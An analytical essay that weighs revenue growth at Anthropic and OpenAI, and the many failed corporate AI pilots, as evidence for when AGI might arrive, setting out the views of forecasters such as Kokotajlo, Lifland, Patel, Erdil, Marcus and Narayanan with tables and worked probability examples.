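| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Years to $10 trillion | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Larsen's first premise | 2.1 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
| 4.6-fold | Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | 3.2 | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |
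| Threefold | OpenAI and Anthropic combined in 2024 | 4.4 | Early 2029 | Early 2031 |
| 2.4-fold | Anthropic's run-rate, August to October 2026 | 5.5 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Twofold | A further slowdown | 7.0 | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |

If growth settles at twofold and the rest of the argument holds, the range ends five years later than Larsen's. The lower end hardly changes, because Anthropic passes $100 billion within four months at any of these rates.

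### The growing puppy

One critic compared Larsen's reasoning to a forecast about a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks. At that rate it will outgrow Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books, and since only a mutant could do that, the forecaster concludes that the puppy is a mutant. The obvious reply is that people have seen many puppies stop growing, whereas AI could in principle do all the work that people do, so no one knows how large it could get.

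The critic accepted this but kept a narrower objection. If Anthropic can earn $10 trillion only with AGI, then every future in which it does so by 2028 is also a future with AGI by 2028:

probability of $10 trillion by 2028 ≤ probability of AGI by 2028

A forecaster who gives AGI by 2028 a 10% chance must therefore give the trend at most a 10% chance of continuing. Larsen's argument alone gives her no reason to change either number, and she can infer from her doubts about AGI that the trend will probably break. Likewise, anyone who is 60% confident in the trend must be at least 60% confident in AGI by 2028.

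This objection works against revenue that Anthropic hasn't earned yet, but not against the $81 billion, which Anthropic reached without AGI. That figure is ordinary evidence, which forecasters can weigh by asking how likely such growth was under each view. Larsen's defenders made the related point that removing the word AGI leaves a claim that Claude will take over large parts of the economy within a few years if growth continues. That version isn't circular, but it depends entirely on the first premise.

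### Whether $10 trillion would need AGI

Large revenue does not prove intelligence. Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, so $100 billion looks very low as a sign of AGI. One answer is that Walmart mostly captures spending that would otherwise go to other shops, while AI companies sell something people did not buy before. That weakens the comparison a little, but it doesn't explain why AGI should come at $100 billion rather than ten times that.

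The upper end is easier to defend. To earn a tenth of world output, a company would have to sell AI to almost every industry, and it couldn't sell to some of them if its AI lacked any major skill. But the world already spends trillions on engineers, doctors and lawyers. An AI only somewhat better than today's might reach $10 trillion after spreading through the economy for ten years if it were excellent in those fields, even if it were poor at comedy or at designing better AI.

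That objection is a good one, and the best answer is to add a deadline to the premise. If a company reached $10 trillion in revenue by 2029, there would have been too little time to build specialised products around a mediocre model and wait for old firms to reorganise, so the AI would have to be close to a drop-in replacement for professionals. Diffusion could explain much of the revenue if the company reached that level in 2035. A slowdown therefore weakens the argument both by delaying the date and by making the eventual revenue weaker evidence of AGI.

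### The limit set by computing

Daniel Kokotajlo, Larsen's colleague, doubted the first premise because an AI company needs computing to serve its customers:

revenue = computing used for customers × revenue per unit of computing

He argued that Anthropic had grown largely by giving customers a growing share of its computing, and that it could not do that forever. He expected its total computing to roughly triple in a year. Tenfold annual growth would then also require revenue per unit of computing to more than triple every year.

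Soon afterwards, Anthropic tripled its run-rate in one quarter. Kokotajlo admitted he was surprised but stood by the reasoning. The company's accounts suggest that he identified the right quantity but underestimated how far it could rise. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing used to serve customers rose about sixfold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The company can't easily repeat that increase, because its prices started close to cost.

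Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gave more recent figures in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (no relation). He estimated that a megawatt of computing capacity costs $10 million to $15 million a year and earns Anthropic up to $50 million. He said Anthropic and OpenAI each started 2026 with about 2 gigawatts or less and would each end the year with more than 5.

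To stay on the tenfold trend, Anthropic would have to earn far more per megawatt of computing than it does now. If each company's computing keeps tripling, it will reach about 54 gigawatts at the end of 2028. To earn $10 trillion from that, Anthropic would need $185 million per megawatt across everything it runs, including the computing it uses for research. It now earns $81 billion on roughly 5 gigawatts, or about $16 million per megawatt. Newer chips do three to five times as much work per watt, which would cover part of the difference. Anthropic could also move computing from research to customers, who accounted for only about a fifth of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, but then it would have less for building the next model.

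As a rough comparison, Dwarkesh Patel calculated that if a gigawatt could do the work of a million office workers who earn $100,000 each, it would bring in $100 billion a year, or $100 million per megawatt. The tenfold trend requires nearly twice that much revenue per megawatt. Dylan Patel considered even 50 gigawatts per company a very aggressive goal, because the two companies would have to buy 70% to 80% of the world's new capacity in 2028, which would drive up the price.

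Dylan Patel also mentioned that the companies had been holding back some of their strongest models for safety reasons, which lets competitors catch up with the models on sale. Revenue can then stall while the best AI keeps improving, which makes revenue a weaker gauge of progress.

### Ordinary companies slow down

It is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to double that revenue in a year, as You and Bye point out. If the AI companies followed the usual pattern, their growth would slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and eventually to the 20% or 30% of today's technology giants. The few precedents for faster growth are discouraging. During the pandemic, Zoom and the vaccine maker Moderna each had revenue above $1 billion a year and more than doubled it within about a quarter, but both soon stopped growing.

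Those companies each had one product and one sudden rise in demand. An AI company replaces its main product several times a year, and it can keep growing if each replacement opens up new uses. On this view, rapid growth that continues to $100 billion and beyond is stronger evidence about AI's prospects than equally rapid growth from $1 billion, because a single successful product becomes a less plausible explanation as revenue rises.

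The method can fail badly, as OpenAI's revenue shows. For most of 2023 that revenue grew at a rate of nearly fourteenfold a year, and it ended the year at a run-rate of about $1.6 billion. A forecaster who extended that growth would have expected $22 billion at the end of 2024 and over $300 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figures were $5.5 billion and about $20 billion. Using the same trend and Larsen's second premise, the forecaster would have predicted AGI between the middle of 2025 and the spring of 2027. By 2026 Anthropic's growth was the more striking trend, partly because OpenAI's had already slowed.

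Eli Lifland, another member of the AI Futures Project, raised this problem more generally, pointing out that OpenAI's and Nvidia's revenues give different dates. Choosing Anthropic also implies an oddly large gap between it and OpenAI. If Anthropic reached $10 trillion at the end of 2028 while OpenAI continued on its own slower path, OpenAI would be at about $800 billion, less than a tenth of Anthropic's size, and would do better to rent its computing power to Anthropic than to use it. Such a gap is hard to believe in a market where programmers moved from Claude Code to Codex within weeks.

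Using the two companies' combined revenue avoids that choice. If it tripled every year from $131 billion at the end of October 2026, it would reach $10 trillion in just under four years, in late 2030. That seems a fairer starting point than Larsen's 2028, though it still assumes that growth never falls below its 2024 rate.

### Kokotajlo, Lifland and a model with capabilities in it

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about how much weight revenue growth deserves as evidence on AGI timelines. In late 2025, frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. The simplest extrapolation put it at $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Kokotajlo gave that extrapolation some weight. He trusted it less than the group's own model, but he didn't think it was much worse than the model's main input at the time, the trend in the length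 of coding tasks AI can complete. Ideally, he would combine the two.

Lifland thought extrapolating revenue was useful but provided much less evidence than the model. Revenue growth usually slows, so a constant growth rate is a bad default assumption. Past start-ups are no better as a guide, because none grew to the size of the world economy, and extrapolating from them would imply that AGI never comes. He argued that predicting when growth will depart from its trend requires thinking about what AI will be able to do, so you might as well forecast capabilities directly.

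The AI Futures Project took a step in that direction in August 2026. Its model forecasts an "Automated Coder", defined as AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the model's three methods for dating that milestone uses revenue, but it ties revenue to capability instead of to the calendar. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

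revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The forecaster then guesses what the leading company will earn when it first has an Automated Coder, and works out the score and date at which revenue would reach that figure. Suppose the guess is $1 trillion, a number invented for this example. That is fifteen times Anthropic's $65 billion in July, a rise that corresponds to about 18 points. The index was rising by 15 points a year, so the milestone would be 14 months away. The group expects Anthropic's growth to slow, however. If 15 points bring only a sixfold rise, reaching $1 trillion would take 23 points and 18 months.

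This answers part of Lifland's objection. In the model, capabilities and revenue both grow more slowly if companies build data centres more slowly, and faster if AI speeds up AI research. But the group acknowledges that the formula leaves out prices, profit margins and the share of computing that goes to customers. For example, OpenAI's run-rate was flat in the autumn of 2026 after price cuts of up to 80% on one of its models, and a forecaster using the formula could mistake this for a halt in progress.

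The group gives the most weight to a different method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, because the level that would count as full automation is clearer. In Kokotajlo's median estimates, AI doubles programmers' speed today, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. Increasing the gain from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028.

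All three methods gave similar dates, which impressed Kokotajlo. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously biased their guesses towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while making them.

Revenue growth has affected Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was faster progress in coding agents, and they cited Claude Code's $2.5 billion revenue run-rate and Anthropic's continued tenfold revenue growth as supporting evidence. In August their group reported slightly shorter timelines again. Lifland's was still longer than Kokotajlo's, partly because he allows more for mistakes in the forecasting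 model.

### Epoch AI's successive growth curves

In an August 2026 analysis, You and Bye ask what would have to be true for revenue growth to continue, and they don't use revenue to set a date for AGI. A successful technology usually follows an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then saturation. Several S-curves in a row can look like one long exponential if each new curve begins before the last one flattens. ChatGPT started one such curve, and the coding agents of late 2025 started another. You and Bye suggest that the next curves might start with AI that can carry out large projects, or AI that automates office work in general.

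A hypothetical example shows how growth would depend on those thresholds. If a new capability arrives every 18 months and opens a market five times as large as the last, revenue grows nearly threefold a year for as long as new capabilities keep coming. If one arrives every two years instead, revenue grows a little over twofold a year. If coding is the last large market that AI can open without a further breakthrough, growth fades within a year or two, however smooth it was before. Forecasters can't tell from past revenue how many thresholds remain.

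The distinction between progress and diffusion matters so much to forecasters because diffusion slows after a few years in any one market, while progress can start new growth curves. They also describe a loop between the two, in which revenue attracts investment, investment buys computing, and computing produces better AI, which brings in more revenue. Revenue is therefore partly a cause of progress as well as a sign of it. A long stall in sales would be a reason to expect AGI later, even if it were not evidence about the quality of current models.

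The combined revenue of the leading AI companies was about a thousandth of the world economy in August 2026. If it tripled every year, a naive extrapolation by You and Bye has it reaching the size of the world economy in six years. On the same trend, the AI companies would match the largest technology companies in one to two years and a year's growth of the entire world economy in less than four. You and Bye don't consider this a reasonable forecast. It is best read as a series of annual tests of whether revenue is still tripling, with each year of tripling leaving one year fewer on the extrapolation.

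The first test comes in August 2027, when combined revenue will exceed $300 billion if it has tripled. You and Bye think that if revenue passes this test and benchmark scores keep rising until then, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if progress stops at that point. Revenue grew 25% in roughly the three months to the end of October. If that pace continues, it will reach about $275 billion by August 2027, slightly below the threshold. Passing the test would still leave much uncertainty about whether AI will go beyond a trillion-dollar industry and reach AGI, since their own scenario gets to a trillion dollars through diffusion alone.

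### Patel's comparison with wages

Forecasters with longer timelines have stressed how small the same revenue is. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, compared it with the tens of trillions of dollars a year that the world's knowledge workers earn. If AI were as capable as those workers, he argued, companies would gladly spend trillions on it. He put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower and concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as people. He defined AGI as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs and expected it in ten or twenty years.

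Patel rejected the usual explanation for the gap, that technology takes a long time to spread. Companies hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones and new staff need months to settle in. An AI worker with human abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read a company's entire message history in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. The most likely reason businesses weren't buying such workers was that none were available.

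His figure of four orders of magnitude was too high. When he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $30 billion a year. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, which is one reading of "tens of trillions", the gap was a factor of 1,000, or three orders of magnitude. By the end of October 2026, ten months later, it had shrunk by three-quarters to a factor of about 230, which is still very large.

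Patel's argument also makes that shrinkage harder for him to dismiss than for most people with longer timelines. If revenue is low mainly because models are weak, and not because diffusion is slow, then fast revenue growth should mainly reflect improving models.

Wages are an unreliable target, however, because AI may be much cheaper than the people it replaces. Suppose AI could do all the work of people who earn $30 trillion, and competition pushed its price down to a tenth of their wages. AI companies would then take in $3 trillion for the same amount of work, well short of $10 trillion despite full automation. Dylan Patel has said that most of the value of AI so far has gone to its users, and that a million extra software engineers would lower the price of software engineering. Revenue can therefore understate AI's capability as well as overstate it.

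In December 2025 Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 but would not have automated all knowledge work. Revenue is running ahead of that schedule, and at threefold growth OpenAI and Anthropic would pass $300 billion in the summer of 2027. In his 2026 conversation with Dylan Patel, he still described the models as far from able to do a whole white-collar job. But he now forecasts that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that some knowledge work would remain unautomated by then.

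### Erdil's count of missing capabilities

Ege Erdil told Patel in a 2025 interview that he expected AI to be able to do everything a remote worker can by around 2045. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu, also interviewed, expected this about five years sooner.

In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a recording of the same conversation, they explain how they arrived at such late dates. They counted the major abilities AI had gained over the previous 10 or 15 years, estimated how many more it needs before it can transform the economy, and compared that with how fast computing has grown. They rejected an approach associated with the economist Robin Hanson, which is to extrapolate from the tiny share of the economy that AI has automated and conclude that full automation will take centuries.

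The approach they rejected produces a forecast that depends heavily on the choice of curve. OpenAI and Anthropic added roughly $85 billion of combined annualised revenue in the year to August 2026. Their revenue would take more than a thousand years to reach the size of the world economy if it grew by that amount every year, but about six years if it grew by the same percentage as in their slowest recent year. The steady acceleration since 2023 clearly favours the second curve so far, but neither curve comes with a reason to expect it to hold for long.

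As Erdil counts progress, 2026 revenue would be evidence that AI had gained one more important ability, working on software over many steps, but it wouldn't show how many others are missing. He also trusts benchmarks less than forecasters with shorter timelines do. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between him and Lifland, who can agree with him about future scores and still expect AGI much sooner. Erdil's lower trust in benchmarks gives him more reason to care about what customers pay for, so strong revenue growth should count for more with him than another test score.

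He has since moved somewhat earlier, and his median for full automation is now 2040. The milestones are worded differently, so the true shift could be larger or smaller than five years.

### Past revenue forecasts and what happened

Forecasters have mostly guessed too low on AI companies' revenue. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people predicted several measures of AI progress for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the respondents did fairly well on benchmarks but underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by nearly half. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall, made almost the same mistake.

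The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, did better. It describes how AI might automate coding and reach superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the scenario gave its fictional leading company $18 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI had about $20 billion.

The companies underestimated their own growth. Epoch AI cites investor reports that OpenAI was budgeting for about 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less. The figures below are annualised, and those for 2026 are not final.

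| Forecast | What it covers | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Cotra | The same | About $17 billion | About $30.5 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| *AI 2027* | Leading company, 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion by the end of October |
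| Anthropic's projection | Its growth in 2026 | Fourfold or less | Ninefold by the end of October |
| OpenAI's budget | Its growth in 2026 | 2.2-fold | About 2.5-fold by the end of September |
| Larsen's trend | Anthropic, end of 2026 | $100 billion | $81 billion by the end of October |
| Cotra | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, December 2026 | $110 billion | About $131 billion by the end of October, without xAI |

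Part of the error for 2025 came from an outdated baseline. The survey gave forecasters a baseline of $4.7 billion for the three companies' combined revenue, but it used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct baseline. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold, so most of the error would have remained even with that correction. Cotra forecast nearly four times the baseline she was given. The same multiple of the correct baseline would have been $24 billion, much closer to the actual revenue.

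The AI Digest respondents badly underestimated revenue, even though half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. This led Epoch AI to suggest that AI might be an even bigger deal than its enthusiasts thought. It also makes the result less useful for choosing between timelines. If people who expect AGI within five years didn't foresee the growth, then it didn't follow from their view in any simple way, and they can't claim it as a successful prediction. Patel had written that models were becoming impressive at the pace shorter-timeline forecasters expect but useful only at the pace longer-timeline forecasters expect. Revenue is the clearest exception to that pattern.

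*AI 2027* offers a better test because it forecast both revenue and capabilities. Revenue at the end of 2025 was slightly above its forecast, but progress on its measures as a whole was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The authors' estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research had barely reached the level they had assumed for the start of the scenario. AI companies had therefore reached a given level of revenue with less automation of research than the authors had expected. Anyone who dates AGI by revenue should therefore raise the revenue threshold, which makes the predicted date later.

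The result for 2026 depends on which company is compared with the scenario's leading company. Anthropic, which reports gross revenue, passed the scenario's $55 billion by July, while OpenAI, which reports net revenue, was still at about $50 billion at the end of November. By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's.

For growth in 2026, extending the trend by one year worked better than relying on the companies' own judgement or looking for early signs of a slowdown. Epoch AI had found weak evidence that after July 2025 Anthropic's growth slowed to about sevenfold per year, and the run-rate then tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The slowdown of late 2026 could also turn out to be a false alarm. But Larsen's conclusion requires the trend to hold for two more years, over which revenue would have to grow another hundredfold,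 and one year of success is little evidence that it will.

Cotra's median forecast for December 2026 was $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. Unless sales fall sharply in the last weeks of the year, the outcome will again be above her median, though well inside that range.

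## How forecasters read the failed pilots

Forecasters with longer timelines attribute the many failed pilots either to models lacking an ability most jobs require or to organisations taking decades to make use of a new technology. Those with shorter timelines tend to answer that pilots are weak evidence about AGI, whatever made them fail.

### Models that don't learn on the job

In June, two months before the MIT report made news, Patel (2025) argued that large companies hadn't rebuilt their work around language models because it was hard to get "normal humanlike labor" out of the models, not because managers were stodgy. He thought the models most lacked continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it.

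A language model starts each session with the abilities it had when its developer finished training it, while a new video editor learns what her employer likes, notices her own mistakes and keeps improving. The model's user can write down what went wrong last time, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one, which wouldn't teach anyone to play however good the notes became.

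Patel had run what amounts to a small pilot, spending perhaps a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy his podcast's transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten. The model began to make good suggestions after he had rewritten several bad paragraphs, but it lost that improvement when the session ended. He still hired a person for the work. His case is informative because he had no procurement department or old software to slow him down, and he badly wanted the tools to work.

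The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecast was then about as long as Patel's, doubted that this showed a missing ability. He thought some extra training on Patel's examples would probably have solved those tasks, but no company had made that easy for customers. He also thought something other than a lack of on-the-job learning held AI back on most useful tasks. Coding agents at the time couldn't match a programmer who had three hours, usually because they got confused or handled long tasks badly. A programmer learns little about a job in three hours, so those failures had another cause, which each new model was reducing.

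In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) dismissed the alternative explanation, slow diffusion, as "cope" for missing capabilities. He argued that firms would readily hire an AI that worked like a person. He also borrowed the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy at once, so an AI with the same abilities should too. The comparison works better for some jobs than for others. Many countries make foreign-trained doctors pass exams and repeat training before they can practise, however good they are, and an AI doctor is unlikely to face fewer rules.

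The December essay also explains how a tool can do well in a demonstration and badly in use. Patel described a dinner at which a biologist said her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train a model for. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a worker makes a hundred such small judgements a day. Training a model for each one would cost more than it saved. Patel argued that people are valuable because they don't need this separate training for each judgement.

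### What Gary Marcus made of the MIT report

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models lack something essential, and journalists treated the MIT report as support for him. Lichtenberg (2025), *‘It’s almost tragic’*, a Fortune article published six days after the story broke, lists the 95% figure among the events that seemed to prove him right. Marcus himself attributed the fall in technology shares mainly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that month and which he found underwhelming. His closest reference to the report was a remark that signs from the past few days suggested people were "finally noticing". Marcus (2025), *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking*, a New York Times essay published ten days later, calls the chances of AGI by 2027 remote and does not mention the report.

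Marcus's argument didn't depend on the failed pilots. He thinks language models fail to build world models, meaning internal representations of how things work and what state they are in. A chess player keeps track of the board, for instance, but the models of 2025 still made illegal moves after training on huge numbers of games. He also thinks AI needs some built-in concepts, such as time and causality, and more than one mechanism for thinking. He would have expected such models to disappoint companies, but he had formed his view of them years earlier.

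He used business returns more directly the following spring. The ninth reason in Marcus (2026), *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)*, is that most companies investing in AI "aren't getting huge returns". He expected this to change only after radical advances that could be a decade or more away. His claim about returns is hard to dispute, since only about 6% of McKinsey's respondents reported a large effect on profit. But we can't tell from low returns whether an advance is missing, or which one.

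Two of Marcus's other reasons are better evidence that AI lacks a necessary ability. The payments company Klarna announced in early 2024 that AI agents were doing the work of 700 customer service staff, and it froze hiring. By spring 2025 it was hiring again because it had decided that some of the work needed people. Klarna had adopted AI quickly, so organisational slowness can't explain why it reversed course. Marcus also cited the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on jobs that people can do entirely over the internet. Agents completed fewer than 4.5% of the jobs adequately, in a test that didn't require any company to reorganise.

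Another test that spring gave nearly the opposite impression. Fortune (2026) reported that expert judges preferred the newest models' work to people's 83% of the time on 220 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The tasks took people seven hours on average. Both results can be right, because producing one document that an expert prefers is easier than finishing a whole job that a client would accept. A company running a pilot usually needs something closer to the whole job.

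### Organisations that change slowly

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor give the fullest account of slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, which came out in April 2025, before the MIT report. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world at the pace and in the manner of earlier general-purpose technologies. The paper counts electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

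They separate three steps. Invention produces a new AI method or model, innovation turns it into a useful product, and diffusion spreads the product through the economy. A review in the legal journal Jotwell illustrates the steps with law firms. Training a new language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms in general to adopt the tool is diffusion. A pilot comes between the last two, when one firm tests whether the product fits its work.

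Each step has its own pace, so faster invention may not speed up the whole process much. Suppose a model that reads medical scans takes two years to develop, another year to turn into a product, and two more to get through regulatory approval. The first hospitals then spend three years retraining staff and deciding who is responsible for mistakes, and the rest take ten more to follow, for a total of 18 years. If AI researchers developed the model in half the time, the total would fall to 17. This example is invented, but it illustrates why Narayanan and Kapoor can see models improving rapidly and still expect the whole process to take decades. They think the delays will be longest where errors are dangerous, because institutions and regulators limit how fast people can adopt AI there. They also distrust benchmarks as a guide to economic effects. Passing a lawyers' exam shows that a model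 can answer exam questions, which is a small part of what lawyers do.

This view doesn't depend on the models being weak. The economist Tyler Cowen guesses that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, and he has stressed that his guess isn't based on pessimism about the models.

For the same reason, slow organisations are weaker evidence about AGI than they first appear. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". When AGI will arrive is a separate question. Someone could accept his whole account and still expect AGI by 2030, followed by 20 years in which hospitals and courts decide how to use it.

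Slow adoption would delay AGI itself if developers needed experience from real workplaces to build it. In his December essay, Patel expects AIs to get better mainly by doing jobs and pooling what they learn, as people do, which suggests developers might need that experience at least for later improvements. If hospitals keep AI out, it can't learn from working in them. AI companies can partly make up for the missing experience by paying experts to write training tasks, which they already do on a large scale.

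### Why the two explanations compete

Forecasters and journalists often combine these arguments. Fortune, for example, grouped Marcus with Narayanan, Kapoor and the economist Daron Acemoglu in a "patient" camp that expects both flawed models and the difficulty of changing organisations to slow adoption. The MIT report's "learning gap" encouraged this because, as Estrada presented it, readers could take it either as a criticism of companies or as Patel's complaint about the models.

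But each explanation weakens the other as a use of the same failed pilot. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model lacks the ability a job needs and, independently, a 50% chance that the company is too slow to use any model well. Either problem is enough to make the pilot fail, and without them it succeeds. When it fails, her probability that the model lacks the ability rises to 67%:

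0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

Then she learns that the pilot would have failed with any model, so her probability falls back to 50%. The more she blames the organisation for the failure, the less she can learn from it about the model. The model and the organisation may both have problems, but she can't count one failure as full evidence of both.

Individual cases point in different directions. Klarna and Patel's podcast, for example, adopted AI willingly and were disappointed. But the employees in the MIT study who used chatbots on their own while official projects stalled found the models good enough for at least some of their work.

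The two explanations also imply different futures. If Patel is right about what AI lacks, firms should adopt it quickly once it can learn on the job, and its economic value should jump. He expected early, flawed versions of continual learning to come first, so there would be some warning before the jump. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, product development and reorganisation would still take years after such an invention. A forecaster who believes both explanations without noticing the conflict may expect AGI to arrive late and the economy to respond slowly afterwards, although Patel's argument doesn't support expecting a slow response.

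### Why shorter-timeline forecasters give pilots little weight

In his February 2026 reply to the MIT report, Wiblin objected, among other things, that the tools were old. He said the models of 2024 couldn't work out that a marble would fall out of an upturned cup. He concluded that the study was too weak for anyone to learn anything new about AI from it, in either direction. This conclusion goes further than saying the pilots went better than reported, and it applies equally to his own recalculated success rate of a quarter.

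Some tools were also badly built. One reader replied to Patel's December essay that programmers got much more out of Claude through Claude Code than through a chat window, and that Claude Code had taken serious engineering to make good. Anyone who judged the models before coding agents existed would have wrongly thought them nearly useless for programming. The models might also become more useful for other kinds of work once someone builds an equivalent tool. The same reader conceded that Claude Code would be useless as an employee working alone, so the reply is better as an explanation of poor returns than as an argument that AGI will arrive early.

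Mowshowitz also answered Patel's June essay. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (Zvi Mowshowitz), he was less sceptical about many of the same points. He expected progress to look uneven, because once the technology is ready and someone works out how to make AI do a task, that task is done. Failure rates can then fall abruptly. Take a job with ten steps, all of which the AI must get right:

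| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first version would fail almost nine times in ten when a company tried it, even though a model only moderately more reliable at each step would usually succeed. The example assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. It shows that a high failure rate is a poor measure of how far away the better model is, but it doesn't show that the better model is coming soon.

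The most important reply is that AI companies could reach AGI before most of the economy has changed. Many forecasters with shorter timelines describe a path on which these companies earn money from a few areas with few barriers, mainly programming, until their models are good enough to help with AI research. The companies then devote more and more computing to that research, which could lead to AGI. On this path, an insurer's claims assistant could keep failing until the last year before AGI.

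Kokotajlo applied this to continual learning in a reply to Patel's June essay. He agreed with most of the essay, and they gave similar dates for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish. Their one serious disagreement was about when AI would be able to learn on the job. Patel gave a 50% chance of this by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected AI to automate coding by early 2028 and then speed up the rest of AI research, so that ideas that would otherwise have taken until 2032 would come within the year.

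In December, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without the learning abilities of a child would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. He also pointed out that AI companies were paying to train models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel, skills that an automated researcher either doesn't need or could pick up once it had learned how to learn. He took this as a sign that the companies expected their models to keep learning poorly. But a company that expected a breakthrough in three years would still want to sell spreadsheet work in the meantime, so this spending is only modest evidence of what it believes.

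AI research also needs money from customers or investors, because its computing costs tens of billions of dollars a year. If disappointed companies cut their spending sharply, AI companies would have less computing for research, and AGI would probably come later, even on Kokotajlo's account. One failed claims assistant has almost no such effect, because coding brings in most of the revenue.

Nor can a forecaster treat successful adoption as evidence for a short timeline and failure as no evidence at all. Suppose she gives AGI within a few years a 50% chance. She would raise that to 70% if surveys found that most pilots paid off, a result she considers only 10% likely. Her probabilities must average out to 50% before she sees the result, so the expected failures have to lower her estimate to about 48%:

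(0.5 − 0.1 × 0.7) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.48

That change is small, so it is defensible to treat the failed pilots as weak evidence about AGI timelines. But anyone who cites Claude Code's sales in support of a short timeline can't defensibly treat the pilots as no evidence at all.

### Whether returns improved with the models

If old models were the main reason pilots failed, returns should have risen as better models arrived. McKinsey's 2026 survey showed no such rise. Forecasters with shorter timelines can reply that surveys lag behind the models, which is reasonable because this one was conducted so soon after coding agents improved. That argument will be much weaker if the 2027 survey also shows no rise.

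Revenue from coding agents counts against the strongest version of Patel's argument. These agents brought in tens of billions of dollars without learning on the job as a person does, so AI can be worth a great deal to companies without that ability. Patel had partly allowed for this. In June 2025 he wrote that an agent's written summaries of its own work would help it more in software than in other work, because so much of software is text, and in December he excluded coding from his claim that AI was providing little value.

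Outside coding, his account held up fairly well until the summer of 2026, when other business uses still brought in little of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The clearest sign against it since then is the sharp rise in customer support's share of AI spending in Ramp's records. Klarna had gone back to hiring people for this kind of work. The spending doesn't show that companies are earning a return, though, and some of them may retreat as Klarna did.

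The flat returns are consistent with organisations being slow to adapt, and so is the spread of AI use. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American businesses using AI has been rising by about eight percentage points a year. At that rate it would take another eight years to reach 90%, and rebuilding a company's work around AI takes longer than starting to use it. Adoption could well speed up, as it often does in the middle of an S-curve.

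The rapid spread of coding agents doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor either, since programmers faced few of the usual barriers to adoption. But it shows that some organisations can change in months when a tool is good enough and few rules restrict its use. Anyone who expects adoption to take decades everywhere has to explain why most office work would resemble medicine more than programming.

Flat returns don't show whether models lack the necessary abilities or organisations are slow to adapt, since either would produce them. Comparing new firms with old ones that use the same models would be more informative. Start-ups have no old procedures to replace, so those in insurance or accounting should profit from AI well before established firms do if organisations are the obstacle, but struggle with the same tasks as those firms if the models are. Many of the heaviest spenders on AI are venture-backed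 companies, which fits the organisational explanation, but nobody seems to have compared their returns with those of older firms doing the same work.

### What the authors concede by late 2026

Patel has changed his forecast the most.

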